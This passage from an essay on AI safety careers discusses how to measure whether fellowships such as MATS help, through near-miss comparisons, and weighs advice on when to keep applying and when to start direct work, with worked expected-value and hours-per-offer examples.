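To find out whether fellows would have succeeded anyway, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing them with near misses. Programmes already have these applicants' scores and contact details. Her preferred method, a regression discontinuity design, works as follows:

1. Choose a programme that scores its applicants and admits those above a threshold.
2. Define success before looking at the results. She suggests working full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure.
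3. Look up what the applicants did next on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. This avoids a survey.
4. Plot success against application score. If the programme makes no difference, success should rise smoothly through the threshold. If the programme helps, success should jump there, and the size of the jump is the estimated effect.

This works only if people just above and just below the threshold are about equally able. The weak link between MATS applications and mentors' ratings suggests that they are. Thomas-Walters also cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. On a ten-point scale, the ratings changed by 0.05 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.37, so individual ratings often changed a lot. One of the two strongest performers had started out "below average". *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by someone who got into MATS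 after being rejected by eight of the nine mentor groups they applied to and by two other fellowships.

The full method needs many applicants near the threshold, and most cohorts are too small. A simpler version compares the success rates of fellows and near misses. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of 60 fellows and 65% of 60 near misses are working in AI safety after 18 months. The gap is 15 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is

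1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 60 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 60) ≈ 0.16, or 16 points.

In the invented example with 60 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from slightly below zero to about 31 points. With 240 in each group, the margin falls to about 8 points, giving a range of roughly 7 to 23. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programmes to pool their data, though a pooled result would be less informative about any one of them. A commenter who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that if a study was too small to detect an effect, people would conclude that the programmes don't work. That would be a mistake in the example with 60 in each group, because the benefit could still be large.

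MATS would not fit the design neatly. It uses application scores to choose who reaches the final stage, but mentors then rank those candidates, so there is no single threshold for admission. The natural comparison group would be waitlisted applicants who were never admitted.

Many applicants who narrowly miss a place reapply, as MATS found, and some will do a different fellowship. Comparing them with fellows would show what a place at MATS adds to people's other options, which is useful to MATS and its funders. But it would understate the effect of fellowships as a whole, because some of the comparison group would have done one.

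An organiser at ML4Good objected that a near-miss study can't measure what the programme does for its best participants, because nobody comparable to them gets rejected. The organiser agreed that the 15th and 16th applicants are about equally good, but said ML4Good runs the programme mainly for the best three participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest people are also the most likely to have succeeded anyway. She accepted that her method would help a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but would help less in deciding whether the programme should exist.

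Neither has evidence about the strongest participants. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the research organisation Apollo Research, has said it would not exist without MATS. If he is right, that one case could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, and a comparison of near misses would not capture it.

### Randomising, and who does the study

A commenter with a global health background wanted stronger evidence and suggested that MATS choose by lottery among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that the field may have only a few years before AGI, so a slightly weaker cohort could do lasting harm. He also said that MATS's main clients are its mentors, who volunteer their time, choose their own fellows and might leave if MATS assigned them people at random. Results would take another 6 to 18 months to appear.

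Thomas-Walters replied that urgency was a reason to use her design, because it relies on past applicants and so wouldn't weaken any cohort or force a fellow on a mentor. Kidd's objections are reasons not to run a lottery, but they don't explain why programmes haven't followed up the people they have already rejected.

The commenter who proposed the lottery pointed out that a programme could study its past applicants privately and publish the analysis only if the result was flattering. Thomas-Walters recommended publishing the definitions and the planned analysis before anyone sees the data, and having someone who doesn't know who got in classify the outcomes. Programmes would also need applicants' consent or another documented legal basis to use their scores in the study, because they collected the scores to make admission decisions. For future rounds, she suggested adding a consent checkbox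 to the application form.

ML4Good, which was not among the 17 programmes, read the audit and then published its own impact assessment, which it had previously used only in a funding application. According to ML4Good, the assessment gives a response rate, an estimate for people who didn't respond, a full cost per outcome and caveats. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good says it aims to include one for its next cohort.

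## When to stop preparing and start doing the work

No programme has published a comparison that would show whether another fellowship is likely to help a newcomer. Newcomers have to rely on conflicting advice. Some experienced people tell them to stop applying, while others tell them to apply for as much as they can.

### The case against applying

In *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, the LessWrong writer Pauliina described starting to move into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and spending about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. Pauliina found this discouraging and concluded that so many people were applying that beginners had practically no chance of getting "entry-level" positions. Pauliina also thought that people who keep practising applications get better at looking competent but not at doing the work.

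Pauliina recommends a complete change of strategy to people who meet four conditions. They expect very powerful AI soon, they have struggled to get a position in AI safety, they can motivate themselves, and they have enough money to fall back on. The method has three steps:

1. Choose the risk you most want to reduce, and the one to three interventions that seem most likely to reduce it.
2. Find out who is already working on those interventions.
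3. Contact them with a specific offer of something you could do for them now.

The first step can take a while. Pauliina read for about two months before settling on an international agreement on "red lines" for AI. One commenter was too overwhelmed by the choice to have any preference. Another, who had spent a long time on the same question, suggested that some people list their top five options and roll dice.

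Pauliina thinks people who want to get things done are unlikely to refuse a sensible offer of free help. The best evidence comes from plex, who encouraged Pauliina to write the post. Plex used to run Alignment Ecosystem Development, the organisation behind AISafety.com, and handed it over to Bryce Robertson, a volunteer who had been helping competently for a while. But Marais also volunteered for AISafety.com, and she reports in *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* that she still had no paid contract. One of the career changers interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* offered to volunteer and found that even volunteering had high barriers.

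Several commenters objected that many people can't afford to work unpaid. One had seen people with families or student debt come under pressure to leave their jobs or degrees, and feel uncommitted if they didn't. Pauliina replied that job applicants already spend unpaid hours on applications and could spend them volunteering instead. This is a good answer for someone with a few spare evenings, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to resign. Another commenter advised people with dependants to concentrate on earning money and fund their own work later from savings. A third suggested having enough savings to last at least six months longer than planned, and preferably a year. Pauliina had help with living costs from the EA Hotel, which provides free or cheap food and accommodation to people working on such projects.

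Some commenters preferred a middle course of keeping the job and finding four to eight hours a week for a project. One of them had organised mentoring programmes and led an AI Safety Camp project this way. That commenter still applied for suitable jobs, because they would rather spend 40 hours a week on AI safety than on something else. For someone with six hours a week, a 20-hour application uses up more than three weeks of project time.

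Another objection was that unskilled policy work can do harm, and that lobbying is hard to start without contacts and credentials. Pauliina answered that the work can be very low-risk, for example noticing mistakes on an organisation's website and offering to fix them. When someone pointed out that Pauliina had gone into policy advocacy this way, Pauliina admitted that they might be incompetent without knowing it, and said they relied on frequent feedback and avoided expensive or risky projects. Those precautions work reasonably well for someone helping on an established project, but less well for someone who starts a campaign alone, since there may be nobody around to notice a mistake.

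One commenter wanted programmes to link to the post in their rejection letters. Another thought applicants would read this as a refusal to pay them, followed by a request to do the same work for free. The first commenter agreed the worry was reasonable but still favoured the link, as long as the letter asked applicants to do only what made sense in their circumstances. The worry is most serious when the organisation sending the letter would benefit from the free work.

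The method also assumes that the newcomer can already do something useful. A commenter on *Stop applying and get to work*, the EA Forum copy of the post, agreed that volunteering beats applying, but only for people who are "relatively good at the work". On LessWrong, someone rejected from a machine-learning course had been told to fill their GitHub page with AI safety projects, which they couldn't do until they had learned machine learning.

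A commenter who entered the field by writing to researchers directly recommended this approach, but warned that most messages lead nowhere and that an individual mentor usually can't offer a stipend or a group of peers. Another commenter became a better writer through the work tests they did when applying, and got useful comments from one organisation. Pauliina noted that only people who get past the first round get these benefits.

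### What an application is worth

Pivotal's calculator is the most explicit case for continuing to apply. It treats an application as a bet, and the calculation comes to this:

expected value = *p* × (stipend + intangible value − income given up) + £10 − (hours × value of an hour)

Here *p* is the applicant's chance of getting in. The intangible value covers the contacts, the help with a career change and the good the research might do, all converted into pounds. The £10 is a small allowance for what people learn by applying.

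One of Pivotal's invented examples is an undergraduate who thinks they have a 2% chance, below Pivotal's estimated average of 3.5%. They would earn £3,000 from part-time work if they didn't do the fellowship. The application takes four hours, and they value their time at £20 an hour. With a £7,500 stipend and an intangible value of £8,000, the result is

0.02 × (7,500 + 8,000 − 3,000) + 10 − 80 = £180.

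The other example is an early-career professional with a 10% chance, who would give up £16,000 in salary. The application takes three hours at £60 an hour, and the intangible value is £10,000:

0.10 × (7,500 + 10,000 − 16,000) + 10 − 180 = −£20.

If the professional finishes the form in two hours, the result rises to £40. It would also turn positive if they put the intangible value, which Pivotal says is very hard to estimate, at £11,000. The calculator is clearest for people with little income to lose, such as the undergraduate, whose result stays positive (at £20) even if the intangible value is zero.

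Pivotal benefits from having more applicants, and its closing advice favours applying. It tells people to apply if they get a negative answer that feels wrong, trusting their gut, or a positive answer they feel unsure about, trusting the numbers. It says that someone with a 1% chance, a strong job, time worth £100 an hour and doubts about working in AI safety probably shouldn't apply.

A commenter who found the low acceptance rate demotivating made some good points against the calculator. Someone who is already making as many applications as they have energy for has to give up another one, perhaps with better odds, to apply for the fellowship. Applications with better odds also teach more, because they more often lead to an interview, and repeated rejection wears people down. Pivotal replied that applicants can allow for this by putting a higher price on their time, up to £200 an hour if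 they hate applying. It also thought that what people would otherwise do during the fellowship matters far more than a few hours spent filling in forms.

The calculator also covers only the applicant's side. *New talent is coming to AI safety* estimates that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, the 499 who don't get it account for 1,996 of the 2,000 hours.

### How many hours an offer costs

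By a simple estimate, applying seems very time-consuming. If each application takes 20 hours and has a 4% chance of success, an applicant needs an average of 25 applications per offer, which is 500 hours, or more than 12 full working weeks. After 25 applications, the applicant would still have about a 36% chance (0.96²⁵) of having no offer.

But few applicants have average odds. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 applicants have a 31% chance of an offer and the other 90 have a 1% chance. The average is still 4%. If each application takes 20 hours, a strong applicant would spend about 65 hours per offer and a weak one 2,000.

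Most applicants also don't spend the full 20 hours, because programmes reject them first. If the form takes 4 hours, and only a quarter of applicants go on to another 16 hours of tests and interviews, the average application takes 8 hours. An offer then takes 200 hours on average, not 500. *Don't think, just apply (usually)* points out that an applicant only ever has to decide whether the next stage is worth the time. It suggests about 20 applications a year for people looking for work.

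One student who applied to seven programmes for 2025 and 2026 published the hours spent on each:

| Programme | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| MATS | 22 | Rejected after a work test |
| CHAI internship | 3 | No decision yet |
| MARS | 4 | Rejected in the second round |
| Astra | 15.5 | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |

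The student spent 61 hours on applications and received three offers, about 20 hours per offer. The figure for Astra leaves out a two-hour coding test that the student had already taken for MATS. The student could also reuse answers from the MATS form, so later applications took less time. Luck played a part too, because SPAR first sent a rejection and offered a place only after two mentors asked what had happened. The student was also a strong applicant, with a first-author conference paper and an internship testing AI models for weaknesses.

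*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, an older post, describes one person's applications for 20 jobs at effective altruism organisations, none of which led to an offer. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, or roughly 15 hours each.

Applicants don't know which group they are in when they start, but rejections give them some information. In the invented example, a random applicant has a 10% chance of being one of the strong ones. After five rejections, that falls to

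(0.10 × 0.69⁵) / (0.10 × 0.69⁵ + 0.90 × 0.99⁵) ≈ 2%,

and the chance of success on the sixth application falls from 4% to about 1.5%. Real programmes differ and want different things, so nobody should take the exact figures seriously. The stage matters too. Someone who keeps reaching final interviews has good reason to continue, while someone who has failed five first rounds should probably change something before sending a sixth form. Pauliina's advice suits the second person much better than the first.

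### Which programme, and for whom

Mikhail's *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* gives the fullest version of the view that people should move up through the programmes in stages. He writes only for people who want a full-time job in technical research, and says most such jobs involve running experiments on AI models. These jobs need both research and engineering skills, and most newcomers are short of one. A physicist who has published papers but rarely writes code should work on engineering, for which Mikhail recommends ARENA, in person or by studying its free material with an online group. A software developer needs research experience, which they can get from part-time projects such as SPAR.

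People who already have both skills, such as machine-learning researchers with several publications, should skip the early stages and apply only to the top fellowships or directly for jobs. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* says that some rejected applicants are overqualified and would be better suited to a job.

Mikhail expects most people to need several part-time fellowships in a row, because the first may not produce a strong result. This resembles the cycling that critics complain about, except that he judges each fellowship by what it produces and gives finished work much more weight than another line on a CV. In his rough ranking, a paper at a leading machine-learning conference ranks highest and a LessWrong post or preprint lowest, and being first author helps. He believes, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person admitted to a full-time fellowship already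 has a first-author paper at a leading conference or something equivalent. If so, a second or third part-time project can be sensible, provided the previous one left something unfinished or unproven.

80,000 Hours recommends applying and working at the same time. In an interview recorded in May 2026, its co-founder Benjamin Todd set out a plan for moving into the field within months:

1. Take a crash course in the main problems, organisations and forecasts.
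2. Choose a broad kind of work, such as operations, policy or research.
3. Ask people at the organisations you like how someone with your skills could help, and what would make you the best candidate in three months.
4. Apply widely for jobs and fellowships.
5. Use any spare time for a portfolio project, meaning a real piece of work that you can show to employers.
6. Reassess. If you have no offers, spend one or two years learning a useful skill somewhere else.

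Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Todd, points readers to a longer three-month guide by Matt Beard, an 80,000 Hours adviser. Beard suggests sending about a quarter of applications to dream jobs, half to the main target and some of the rest to jobs outside AI safety that build skills. He tells generalists, who have few fellowships to choose from, to learn by applying for operations jobs or running their own projects. He gives the example of Luca, who built a platform for matching people with AI safety jobs. 80,000 Hours noticed it, put him through its usual assessments and hired him.

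Beard also warns that a side project may not be enough for people without relevant work experience, who might need a year in an intermediate job first. Another post by an 80,000 Hours adviser, *Your goal isn't really to get a job*, suggests starting with projects of 5 to 10 hours to get feedback and find out which skills matter. A newcomer could do several of these in the time the student above spent on one MATS application.

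Three months is probably optimistic. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes someone who found a job three months after leaving software engineering, but they began looking in 2023, when there was less competition for at least some programmes. Mikhail puts the median at a year or more. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect about a year and to check they can afford it. BlueDot rejected its author, then hired them after they taught BlueDot's course at their university without being asked. None of these writers has data on how long people take, and 80,000 Hours' advisers may remember the quick successes best.

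### Building skills elsewhere

Older advice from Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was not to rush into an AI job that was only a moderately good fit. He thought people should, if necessary, stay out of the field while they built skills and waited for a much better match. He reasoned that people are generally far better at their jobs than at anything else they do, and that how much good they achieve depends on choosing the right job and having good judgement.

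This advice works best for skills that other industries teach well. Karnofsky's example was information security, where AI companies struggled to hire and newcomers could learn from a large profession outside AI. Someone who wants to study how language models deceive people will find fewer mentors in other industries. Karnofsky also told people to build the savings and freedom to change jobs later, which would meet Pauliina's fourth condition.

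Karnofsky and Pauliina disagree mainly about urgency. If AI companies automate most AI research by 2028, a two-year detour could use up most of the time in which a person might have helped. Todd takes that possibility seriously and still recommends the detour to people with no offers. This is consistent because they aren't turning down an AI safety job to take the detour. They can also keep a small project going in the evenings and hear about openings through it.

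### A test for taking another programme

Most of this advice fits one test, though none of these writers puts it this way. Another programme is worth taking if it supplies something specific that the person lacks and direct work would not supply it sooner. This is usually a skill, a finished piece of work or a referee whom employers trust. The comparison has to include the wait between applying and starting. If a three-month fellowship closes applications four months before it starts, it can't provide a reference until at least seven months after the person applies.

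Suppose a physicist called Leila has published several papers but has never trained a neural network, and nobody in AI safety knows her work. She tried ARENA's online material alone and gave up after two weeks. Two research teams turned down her offers of help because they needed someone who could write code. Leila should apply to ARENA's bootcamp, which would teach her the skill those teams needed, probably faster than she would learn it alone. If she had been getting through the online material at a good pace, she could skip the bootcamp and look for a mentored project.

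Tomas, also invented, is a software engineer with a young child and a full-time job. He has taken BlueDot's course, attended ARENA and done two SPAR projects. The second led to a first-author conference paper, and his mentor, who works at an AI safety organisation, would recommend him. He is considering a third SPAR project, which would give him a paper and a reference, but he already has both. Tomas should apply for research engineering jobs now, and ask his mentor whether the organisation has a problem he could work on for six hours a week. If employers turn him down because they doubt he can work without supervision, a project he plans and leads himself would address that doubt better than another one under a mentor. He could still apply for a full-time paid fellowship, since he can't afford to do research unpaid and Mikhail describes those fellowships as "essentially full-time researcher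 positions".
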